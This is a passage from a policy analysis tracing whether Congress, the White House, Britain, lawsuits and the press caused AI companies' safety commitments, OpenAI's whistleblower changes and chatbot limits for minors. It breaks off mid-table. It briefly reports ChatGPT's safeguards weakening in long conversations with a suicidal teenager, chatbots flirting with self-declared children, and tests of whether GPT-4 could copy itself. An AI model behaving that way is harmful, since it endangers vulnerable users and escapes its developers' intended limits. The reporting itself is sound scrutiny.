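The table compares requests from the May 16 hearing with the July text. The middle column shows whether the White House had raised each issue, or a company had acted on it, before the hearing.

| Request on May 16 | Earlier White House request or company practice | July 21 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing (Blumenthal, Altman, Marcus) | DEF CON testing, agreed by May 4 | Included, but companies design the tests |
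| Disclosure of known risks (Blumenthal) | Openness discussed on May 4 | Included |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI (Montgomery) | Watermarking, requested in April | Included for audio and images, not text |
| Testing whether a model can copy itself (Altman) | Outside test of GPT-4 before its March release | Included |
| Access for independent researchers (Blumenthal, Marcus) | Outside experts tested GPT-4 | Partly: chosen experts and bounties |
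| Openness about training data (Marcus) | Requested in April | Missing |
| Safety scorecards (Blumenthal) | None known | Missing, though model reports overlap |
| Licensing by a new agency (Altman) | None known | Missing |
| Liability for harm (Blumenthal, Hawley) | None known | Missing |
| Bans on the riskiest uses (Blumenthal) | None known | Missing |
| Power to withdraw licenses or recall products (Altman, Marcus) | None known | Missing |

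Every request that made it into the commitments had an earlier source outside the hearing. Even Altman's very specific idea of testing whether a model can copy itself came from work OpenAI had already arranged. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had studied whether GPT-4 could act on its own in this way, and Altman mentioned its research in his written testimony.

The absence of licensing and a new right to sue is weak evidence that the senators had little influence, because a company cannot license itself or create a right to sue in federal court by making a promise. A fairer test is whether the companies agreed to requests they could have met alone, such as publishing scorecards, describing their training data or opening their models to independent scientists. They left most of these out too. But the White House had also asked about training data without success, so that omission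 doesn't show that senators had less influence than the administration. More likely, the companies regarded the subject as off limits.

Microsoft came closest to what the hearing had asked for. In a separate list of its own promises, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), it said it would support "a licensing regime" for highly capable models and a national registry of high-risk AI systems. Supporting licensing means backing a law that does not yet exist, which is much easier than obeying one. Licensing might even benefit Microsoft. O'Brien and Miller reported that smaller competitors feared such rules would help rich companies like Microsoft, because newcomers could not afford to comply.

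### The forum and the September signers

The July 25 hearing, at which Amodei testified, probably had nothing to do with the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the next day. Four large companies are unlikely to create a joint organization overnight. They had already promised on July 21 to "establish or join a forum" for sharing safety practices, and Neuberger had asked for that kind of cooperation in April. The forum's stated aims, in Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), were to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against major social problems. These aims closely follow the White House text.

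Fortune (2023) described the forum as a trade organization through which the companies hoped to craft new regulations. The two descriptions are compatible, because a body that writes down the industry's best safety practices also gives lawmakers a ready-made standard. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the commitments but were not founders of the forum. They could still keep their promise by joining later or using another channel.

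On September 12 Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made a matching set of eight promises. The White House called them a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). William Dally of Nvidia testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee that day beside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The hearing may have influenced Nvidia's timing, since a witness benefits from having a new promise to mention, but that would not explain the timing of the other seven companies, which had no witness on the panel. The White House had been welcoming more signers since July, and it hosted the announcement.

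### Why the companies agreed

The 2023 hearings could have helped bring about the voluntary commitments without supplying any of their wording. The strongest argument for their influence is that they made regulation look likely, which gave companies a reason to offer something milder first. Several lawmakers had introduced bills by July, including proposals for licensing and a new agency. The report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser described months of questioning by House and Senate panels, and it said the companies made the commitments both to "forestall, or shape" new rules and to look responsible. Blumenthal had practically invited this in May when he said that the industry didn't have to wait for Congress. The time limit in the text also fits, because its drafters would have had no reason to tie it to future regulation unless they thought regulation might come.

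That clause does not refer to Congress in particular, though. In the summer of 2023, the administration was also preparing an executive order, and European regulators were close to adopting AI laws. According to the same report, the European plans had prompted many of the companies to encourage American rules.

Zients and his White House colleagues wanted voluntary promises partly because they expected binding rules to take a long time. The companies may have signed because they feared Congress would eventually pass such rules. These motives are compatible, but only the companies' would suggest that the hearings contributed to the commitments.

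In their own statements, the companies credited the White House. Microsoft said the commitments were "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration", Meta told FedScoop that it welcomed a "White House-led process", and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* described a process "coordinated by the White House". The companies had good reason to praise the president, since their executives were about to appear with him, but none of them credited a hearing in these statements. OpenAI came closest when its vice president Anna Makanju said that policymakers around the world were considering new laws and that the commitments would contribute to the discussion.

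The commitments would very probably have appeared that summer without the May 16 hearing, and in much the same words. The hearings may still have made some companies more willing to sign. Drafts of the commitments from May and June would help settle this. If they showed that a company refused outside testing on May 10 and accepted it on May 20, the hearing would deserve more credit than the public record now supports.

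The commitments could also have affected Congress. Axios wrote that they might become an excuse to "slow-walk" tougher bills. According to the report in the Honolulu paper, such a weak agreement would probably make little difference to the push for legislation. Microsoft, at least, still supported legislation after signing the commitments. According to its *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith told Blumenthal's subcommittee in September that its leaders' legislative framework was "a strong and positive step".

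### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each later published a safety framework, which addressed the gap Ee and O'Brien had found.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined safety levels with stricter standards for security and release as the company's models became more dangerous. Anthropic would pause training if its precautions fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December as a trial version, rated models from low to critical on hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act independently. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated above medium after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024 and set "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company planned to implement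 the framework by early 2025.

These documents resemble some of the testimony. In May 2023 Altman said that a model should be regulated if it could manipulate people or help create biological agents. Seven months later both abilities were in OpenAI's framework. Amodei warned senators about biological weapons in July, and they were a central concern of Anthropic's policy in September. But in each case the executive was telling senators about risks that already worried his own company's staff. OpenAI's outside testers had examined GPT-4 for disinformation and weapons information before its release in March 2023, and Anthropic had spent six months on its biological study before Amodei described it.

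The frameworks contain little of what the senators had wanted. OpenAI provided for outside audits of its ratings but would choose how often they took place. None of the three companies gave an outsider the power to stop a release, and none accepted liability or a penalty for breaking its own rules.

The companies attributed their safety frameworks to other sources. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the testing team at the Alignment Research Center, with originating the broader idea of a responsible scaling policy. That team had tested GPT-4's ability to act independently and later became METR, whose Chris Painter testified at the "Rogue AI" hearing in 2026. OpenAI announced the team behind its framework in an October 2023 post that cited the White House commitments and the upcoming British summit. Google DeepMind described its framework as part of the wider discussion of "responsible capability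 scaling", the British government's term for such policies.

The hearing schedule offers little evidence that Congress shaped these commitments. Anthropic published its policy a week after the September 12 hearing, which is too little time to write one. The subcommittee's next two hearings, in January and April 2024, were about journalism and election deepfakes.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain's role is easier to trace because it made a specific request and companies answered publicly. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked leading AI companies to set out their policies in nine areas of safety. Electronic Specifier's *Leading AI companies publish safety policies* dates the request to September. One area was responsible capability scaling, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes as a framework for managing risk as companies make their systems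 more capable. Companies would say in advance which risks they would monitor, according to the Electronic Specifier article. They published their answers on October 27, less than a week before the summit opened.

This episode does well on all four tests. The companies published their policies after the UK technology secretary requested them, the policies covered the subjects the government had named, and it is hard to think of another reason for several competitors to publish on the same day. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* attributes the policies to that request, and the government later told Parliament that it had encouraged the companies to publish. Ministers, like senators, have an interest in claiming credit, but here the dates and the content support their claim.

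The request better explains why the companies published their policies than what they thought. Anthropic's policy was already public by then, and its main ideas came from ARC Evals. Still, Britain got written policies from American companies by sending them a list of questions ahead of a date when the answers would matter. A Senate committee could have sent the same list in an oversight letter.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a stronger promise to the British and South Korean governments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level, a commitment missing from the 2023 White House text.

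The Seoul summit's main effect was to commit companies without a framework to writing one by a fixed date. Each company would still choose its own thresholds, and the governments set no penalty for missing the deadline. The summit cannot have inspired the three frameworks that already existed, though it may explain why Google DeepMind published its own four days before the meeting.

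## Whistleblowers, senators' letters and OpenAI's policies in 2024

On May 17, 2024, four days before OpenAI and fifteen other companies made the Seoul commitments, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticize the company. According to Business Insider, the signers could not even acknowledge that the agreements existed.

By August 8, eight members of Congress had written to Altman about these agreements and OpenAI's safety work. Five of them sent a numbered list of questions, and the company answered in writing, so readers can compare what Congress asked for with what it got more closely than they can for the 2023 commitments.

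### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earn gradually. When employees leave, they would normally keep any equity that has "vested", meaning they have already earned it. But in a 2024 exit agreement, OpenAI offered to let a departing employee keep vested equity in return for signing, which implied that anyone who refused could lose it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later testified at the "Rogue AI" hearing, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

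On Saturday, May 18, Altman confirmed that OpenAI's exit documents had a clause about canceling equity. He said the company had never used it and promised to remove it. He also said staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, DT Next reported. If so, the revision began before the Vox story, though Altman mentioned it only afterwards. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democrats in Congress, later cited a May 23 news report that OpenAI had sent a memo releasing former employees from the agreements.

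OpenAI dropped its most criticized terms within a week, about two months before the first letter from Congress. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, attribute the change to media coverage.

### The open letter and the SEC complaint

On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried the signers were not illegal.

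OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces the laws on investment and can act against companies that obstruct tips to it. In a letter dated July 1, they alleged four faults in OpenAI's agreements, which Warren and Trahan later quoted:

- The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
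- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even where the terms broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

The Washington Post revealed the complaint on July 13, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. A day earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams, according to a news story reposted by CapEdge.

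### Twelve questions and OpenAI's answers

On July 22, Democratic senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner and independent senator Angus King wrote to Altman (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Their letter begins with "recent reports" about OpenAI, and its first footnote lists five news articles (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The senators asked twelve questions and requested answers by August 13.

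Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31, and Altman posted a public update on safety the next day. The table compares the senators' main questions with what the two men said.

| Senators' question | OpenAI's answer, July 31 and August 1 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI honor its pledge of 20 percent of computing power for safety research, and how? | Yes, over several years and across the whole company | Pledge already announced; details not given |
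| Will it stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where the agreement is mutual | Already announced |
| Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as barring them from share sales? | It will not cancel vested equity; no answer on share sales | Main point not given |
| How can employees raise concerns? | Anonymous hotline since March; handbook bans retaliation and allows reports to government | Hotline already announced; handbook terms possibly new |
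| Have employees raised concerns about cybersecurity? | No direct answer | Not given |
| Will government agencies get the next foundation model before release? | OpenAI is working toward an agreement on early access | New |

The question about share sales mattered because OpenAI was a private company. Its employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and depended on tender offers, which were sales that the company arranged. If OpenAI excluded former employees who criticized it, they could keep all their shares but be unable to sell them. Kwon's assurance that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's equity did not address exclusion from tender offers.

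NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported the exception for mutual agreements, which applies when the company and the employee have each promised not to criticize the other. This restriction is narrower than the old one, but it still prevents some former employees from speaking freely.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the company had never fulfilled the pledge, and the senators cited that report.

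Kwon replied that the pledge had always covered safety efforts throughout the company. The original announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligent systems, and "AI safety" is a much broader category that could include ordinary work such as stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful instructions. Under the broader definition, OpenAI could meet the target without devoting much to the problem the pledge was supposed to address.

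The senators also described the pledge as more generous than it was. They asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, as if the amount would grow with the company, but OpenAI had promised 20 percent of what it had in July 2023. If its resources later grew tenfold, the pledge would come to only 2 percent of the new total. Kwon used the past tense in his reply, referring to resources the company "had secured", but he did not point out the difference.

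### Grassley, Warren and Trahan follow up

Charles Grassley of Iowa, then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, had separately been looking into OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. His staff spoke with OpenAI's staff on July 19 and July 29 and requested records. On August 1 Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and for the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it.

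Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote a week later and, unlike the earlier writers, could read Kwon's reply. They asked how many reports the hotline he had mentioned had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for making one. They also asked whether the handbook he had mentioned or a signed employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted. This was perhaps the best question in any of the letters, because a handbook that permits employees to report to the government may not protect someone whose contract forbids it.

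They also asked about Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI, and about an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had tested in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

None of these letters came with a subpoena, so publicity was the main pressure available to the writers. Warren and Trahan gave their letter exclusively to The Verge, which published it in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024). Neither follow-up letter seems to have produced a public reply as detailed as Kwon's.

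### The government gets early access

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute was part of NIST, the standards agency that Amodei had wanted Congress to fund. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and work with it on research into testing.

OpenAI's agreement with the institute is the best candidate for a change that the senators caused, because both its timing and its content fit their request. On July 22, they asked whether OpenAI would make its "next foundation model" available to government agencies for testing before release. Within about ten days, Altman said publicly that the company was working with the institute, and five weeks after the letter it had signed the agreement.

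The third test, rival causes, gives much less support to the view that the letter led to the agreement. Anthropic signed a similar agreement at the same time, although the five senators had written only to OpenAI. The institute was negotiating with both companies, and both had promised outside testing at the White House in 2023. The letter may well have led Altman to disclose the talks on August 1, but they had probably begun before it arrived, since ten days is a short time to get close to an agreement with a federal agency.

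Warren and Trahan asked whether the agreement would let the institute delay or halt a release. NIST is not a regulator, and the agreements were voluntary, so the institute could warn OpenAI about a dangerous model but had no power to keep it off the market. In May 2023, Altman had been willing to give an agency that power.

### The hearing of September 17

Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned four former insiders on September 17, at the last hearing in the series that Leach studied. Helen Toner had been on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. William Saunders had worked on the Superalignment team and signed the June open letter. Margaret Mitchell had helped lead an AI ethics team at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

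Saunders told the senators that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The five senators had sought this kind of information in July, when they asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. Saunders had left the company in February, so he could not say whether it had since fixed the problem. But his testimony shows that a hearing with former employees can reveal information that a company may leave out of its letters.

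Toner asked for stronger whistleblower protections, transparency requirements for developers of high-risk systems, and a stronger system of outside audits. Like the employees in June, she wanted Congress to change the law. OpenAI had revised its exit terms and signed the testing agreement before the hearing, so the hearing could not have caused either.

On September 16 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, with the power to delay a model's release. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, and Altman would no longer be a member. In July the senators had asked whether OpenAI planned to involve independent experts in this committee.

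However, the board had set up the committee in May and given it 90 days to review the company's safety practices, so its recommendations were already due around that time. Critics had also been complaining since May that OpenAI was supervising itself. The hearing may have affected the date of the announcement, but there is no good evidence that it affected the decision.

### What the letters changed

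OpenAI first retreated on the exit terms in May, too early for Congress to have prompted it. Congress's role in the July revisions is harder to judge. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had sent employees a further message that month and updated the relevant documents. If OpenAI did this after July 19, when Grassley's staff asked for records, Congress may have sped up the changes. If OpenAI did it earlier in the month, the SEC complaint is a more likely reason, because the SEC could punish the company and the senators could not. Warren and Trahan asked for copies of the May and July messages, which would help settle the question.

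OpenAI also posted several statements on X about topics including its safety committee and the revised contracts. The Decoder's *U.S. senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) describes them as a possible response to the five senators. OpenAI had already taken most of the steps it publicized.

The letters' clearest effect was on the public record. Kwon had to state in writing what OpenAI thought the 20 percent pledge meant, which agreements it would still enforce, and when it had opened its hotline. Warren and Trahan used his answers to ask harder questions eight days later. His reply made some of OpenAI's promises less vague and therefore easier to check, even if it did not make them stronger.

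### What became of the promises

OpenAI acted quickly on early access. When it released a preview of its o1 model on September 12, 2024, it said it had given the American institute early access to a research version. The institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of o1 that December. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

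Schatz returned to several of the 2024 subjects in written questions after Altman's second Senate appearance, in May 2025. In its answers, which appear with the questions in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, OpenAI described its work with the institute as a "productive partnership" for testing national security risks. The arrangement had therefore survived the change of president, but it still gave the government access to models without a veto over them.

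Schatz also asked whether OpenAI still maintained its 2023 White House commitments. Without saying yes or no, the company answered that it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology". When he asked about the Seoul commitments, it said that it "remains committed to fulfilling" them and pointed to a progress report. The contrast suggests that OpenAI deliberately avoided a direct answer to the first question. It may have wanted more freedom, or it may have been reluctant to endorse a Biden administration program while Donald Trump was in office.

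OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it has spent on its 20 percent pledge. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so the company could still claim to be on schedule. To check the pledge, outsiders would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, how much of that has gone to safety work, and what it counts as safety work. The senators' letter produced a partial answer to the last question and none to the first two.

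The promise not to punish employees who speak up is also hard to check. In 2025 OpenAI told Schatz that its staff should be able to raise concerns without fear of reprisal, and that a "Raising Concerns policy" was available to all of them. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself discourages other employees from speaking up.

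### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. His cosponsors included Hawley and Schatz, who had led the July 2024 letter (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report problems to federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress or their own superiors.

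Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill covers reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology. The bill also covers reports that a company failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. This last provision answers the main complaint in the employees' open letter.

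An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court. To win, the employee would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment, but not that it was the only reason. An employee who won could get the job back, twice the lost pay and compensation for other damage. Companies could not use an employment contract or forced arbitration to take these rights away.

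The bill would have helped Kokotajlo only in part. He could have gone to Congress or a regulator regardless of what he had signed, but he wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill does not protect public statements. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend protecting such statements when other reporting has failed or the danger is imminent. They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because the law on unvested equity is unsettled and back pay may not replace it. The omission is serious because OpenAI's power over its former employees had come from their equity.

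Gitau and colleagues identify another weakness in the wording about failing to respond properly. An employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and almost any response would give the company a defense. Employees of outside testing groups might have no protection, since many work for neither the developer nor its paid contractors. Luskin would also cover reports that a company broke its own safety rules, such as the employees' claims about rushed tests of GPT-4o.

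The link between the bill and the events of 2024 is fairly strong. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. His office had obtained the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC in 2024 and questioned OpenAI about it. But Grassley had worked on whistleblower laws since the 1980s, so he might have proposed something similar after only reading about the agreements in the newspapers. His exchange with OpenAI probably influenced the bill's details more than his decision to propose it.

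In July 2026 the bill was still with the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and PolicySoup's tracker, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, recorded no activity on it. Twenty-two groups had urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

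Trahan also returned to the subject that month, when she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a broad draft bill on AI. The draft included its own whistleblower protections but would also displace state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The defense bill was almost done by the fall of 2026, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government. Unless the final text includes the amendment, people at AI companies will probably enter 2027 without a federal whistleblower law written for them. They would still have to rely on general federal laws and on state laws such as California's SB 53, which protects some reports of catastrophic risk.

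## Hearings on chatbots and children, and the companies' new rules for minors

Between mid-August and late October 2025, Meta, OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI each announced new limits on what their chatbots would do with users under 18. Senators were pressing all three companies at the time, as they had pressed OpenAI over its exit agreements a year earlier. But bereaved parents were also suing OpenAI and Character.AI, reporters had obtained Meta's internal rules, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had started asking questions. So much happened in those eleven weeks that nearly every change followed some action by Congress, so the order of events alone does little to show that Congress caused the changes.

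| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Reuters reports on Meta's internal rules for chatbots |
| August 15 | Hawley opens an inquiry into Meta |
| August 26 | The Raine family sues OpenAI, which promises parental controls "soon" |
| August 28 | Common Sense Media publishes critical tests of Meta AI |
| August 29 | Meta announces interim limits for teenagers |
| September 2 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
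| September 11 | The FTC sends orders to seven companies |
| September 16 | OpenAI announces age prediction; parents testify that afternoon |
| September 18 | Hawley demands documents from five companies |
| September 29 | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 28 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act |
| October 29 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for minors |

### What the witnesses asked for

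Hawley's Judiciary subcommittee on crime heard three parents and two experts on September 16 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Matthew Raine testified that his son Adam, 16, first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. Adam died by suicide that April. According to his father, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, six times as often as Adam did. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. A Texas mother testifying as Jane Doe said her son was in residential care after using the same app. All three families had sued.

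No company sent a witness, although social media executives had testified before the full committee in January 2024. Hawley had invited Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but he declined.

Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, asked each witness for the one thing that companies or Congress should do. Their answers, with one addition from later in the hearing, give a fairly precise list to compare with what the companies did:

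- Doe wanted safety testing before a product's release.
- Garcia wanted age checks that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.
- Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum". He later added that a chatbot should never discuss self-harm or suicide with a minor.
- Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, wanted age checks and no AI companions for minors. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner.
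- Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't human. He also wanted chatbots to stop calling themselves therapists, a ban on selling children's data, and clear rules on who is liable for harm.

Two days later Senator Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap by October 17. In the letter, included in his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), he wrote that the testimony had widened an inquiry that began with Meta.

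The FTC had already contacted most of these companies. On September 11 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC said it wanted to know what the companies had done to test their chatbots as companions, limit harm to children and warn parents. Companies have to answer such orders, unlike a senator's letter, but these were part of a study, and the FTC had not accused anyone of breaking the law.

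### Meta

The Reuters report described an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Hawley called for an investigation almost immediately, according to Axios' *Meta chatbot flirting with children requires investigation, senator says* (2025). The next day, Hawley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg asking for every version of the rules and for records showing who had approved and changed them. Meta had already made retractions by then, but Hawley complained that it did so "only after this alarming content came to light".

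Meta went further on August 29, saying its chatbots would stop talking to teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and romance, and would refer them to professional help instead. Teenagers would also lose access to characters such as "Step Mom" and keep only those meant for education and creativity. The Decoder (2025) reported that a Meta spokesperson admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new limits "interim changes".

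These limits came two weeks after Hawley's letter and more than two weeks before the hearing. They addressed his main complaint, though he had asked for documents, not a particular product change. His letter also didn't mention eating disorders, but in tests that Common Sense Media (2025) published on August 28, Meta AI readily promoted both eating disorders and suicide. The limits came a day later, which is very little time to plan such a change. But Torney told the senators that his group had shared its findings with Meta, so the company may have seen them earlier.

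In April 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal had already written to Meta about a Wall Street Journal report that its chatbots had sexual conversations with minors. Blackburn said at the hearing that the senators had received nothing of value in reply, and she quoted an unnamed Meta spokesman who had dismissed the scenario as "hypothetical". Four months after the letter, Reuters had Meta's own document, and the company could no longer call the scenario hypothetical. The leak therefore explains the August changes better than pressure from Congress does, though Hawley's inquiry may still have made it harder for Meta to stop at deleting a few sentences.

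In October Meta announced that parents would be able to block their children from talking to its AI characters and see summaries of the topics they discussed. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that these controls would arrive early in 2026. They partly addressed Torney's complaint to the senators that parents could not turn Meta AI off. But *Meta to add new AI safeguards after teen safety concerns* (Reuters, 2025) shows that Meta was already promising longer-term measures in August. The hearing might have affected what those measures contained or when Meta announced them, but no public evidence shows that it did.

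### OpenAI

OpenAI first promised parental controls on the day the Raine family sued. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said it had planned to publish more after its next major update, but was doing so early because "recent heartbreaking cases" weighed heavily on it. It did not name Adam Raine or the lawsuit. It also admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so the chatbot might first recommend a suicide hotline and many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. Adam's father gave the senators a similar account.

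A week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that within a month parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. It said it had begun work on tools for families earlier in the year. *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit* (Yu, 2025) connected the announcement to the Raine case.

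The first test gives little reason to attribute the parental controls to the hearing, because OpenAI promised them three weeks beforehand, when Hawley's inquiry still covered only Meta. Private contact between OpenAI and the subcommittee's staff could change this conclusion, but there is no public evidence of any before September 2.

Age prediction is a better candidate for a rule shaped by the hearing. On the morning of the hearing, Altman (2025) announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* a system that would estimate a user's age from how they used ChatGPT. If the estimate was uncertain, the system would treat the user as under 18, and in some places OpenAI might ask for identification. ChatGPT would not flirt with minors or discuss suicide with them, even for a piece of fiction. If a minor was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach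 them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

Hawley held up a copy at the hearing and remarked that it "just coincidentally came out this morning". His sarcasm about the date was probably justified. A second announcement that day, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), mostly repeated the parental controls the company had "previously shared". The only new control let parents set hours when their teenager could not use ChatGPT. With so little to add, OpenAI had no obvious reason to discuss the controls again that day, except that Raine was about to testify.

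Altman's announcement matched much of what the witnesses wanted, including Raine's request about suicide. But Altman published it before the hearing began at 2:47 p.m., so he can't have been responding to anything they said there. He might have read their written testimony or anticipated it. Five days earlier, the FTC had also ordered companies to explain how they limited harm to young users.

Altman's explanation was that OpenAI had been "talking with experts". OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), published when the controls launched on September 29, credited Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, among others, and did not mention Congress. It also quoted Torney, who called the controls "a good starting point". Torney had therefore been able to influence OpenAI both privately and through his Senate testimony, and any resemblance between his requests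 and the controls can't show which mattered.

### Character.AI

Character.AI made the most drastic change, announcing on October 29 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. Until that date, it would limit these conversations to two hours a day at first and then gradually lower the limit. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also said it would introduce a system to check users' ages.

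This decision closely matches the requests from Garcia and Torney. It also resembles the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors that Hawley had introduced the day before. Advance news of the bill or Hawley's demand for documents could have prompted the decision, but the bill's introduction can't have, because one day is too short to plan the removal of a company's main product for a whole group of users.

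Character.AI cited "recent news reports raising questions" and "questions from regulators" as its reasons, in a statement quoted by Movieguide. "Regulators" most naturally means agencies such as the FTC, though a company might also use the word for a Senate subcommittee. The news reports may have included one that month by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that a character modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child.

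Character.AI did not mention lawsuits, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the ban to both lawmakers and litigation. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing suggested that the lawsuits prompted it. The company's silence is weak evidence that they played no part, since plaintiffs could use such an admission against it in court.

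### Deadlines and lawsuits

The table compares the main changes.

| Change | First announced | Match with requests to companies | Company's reason | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
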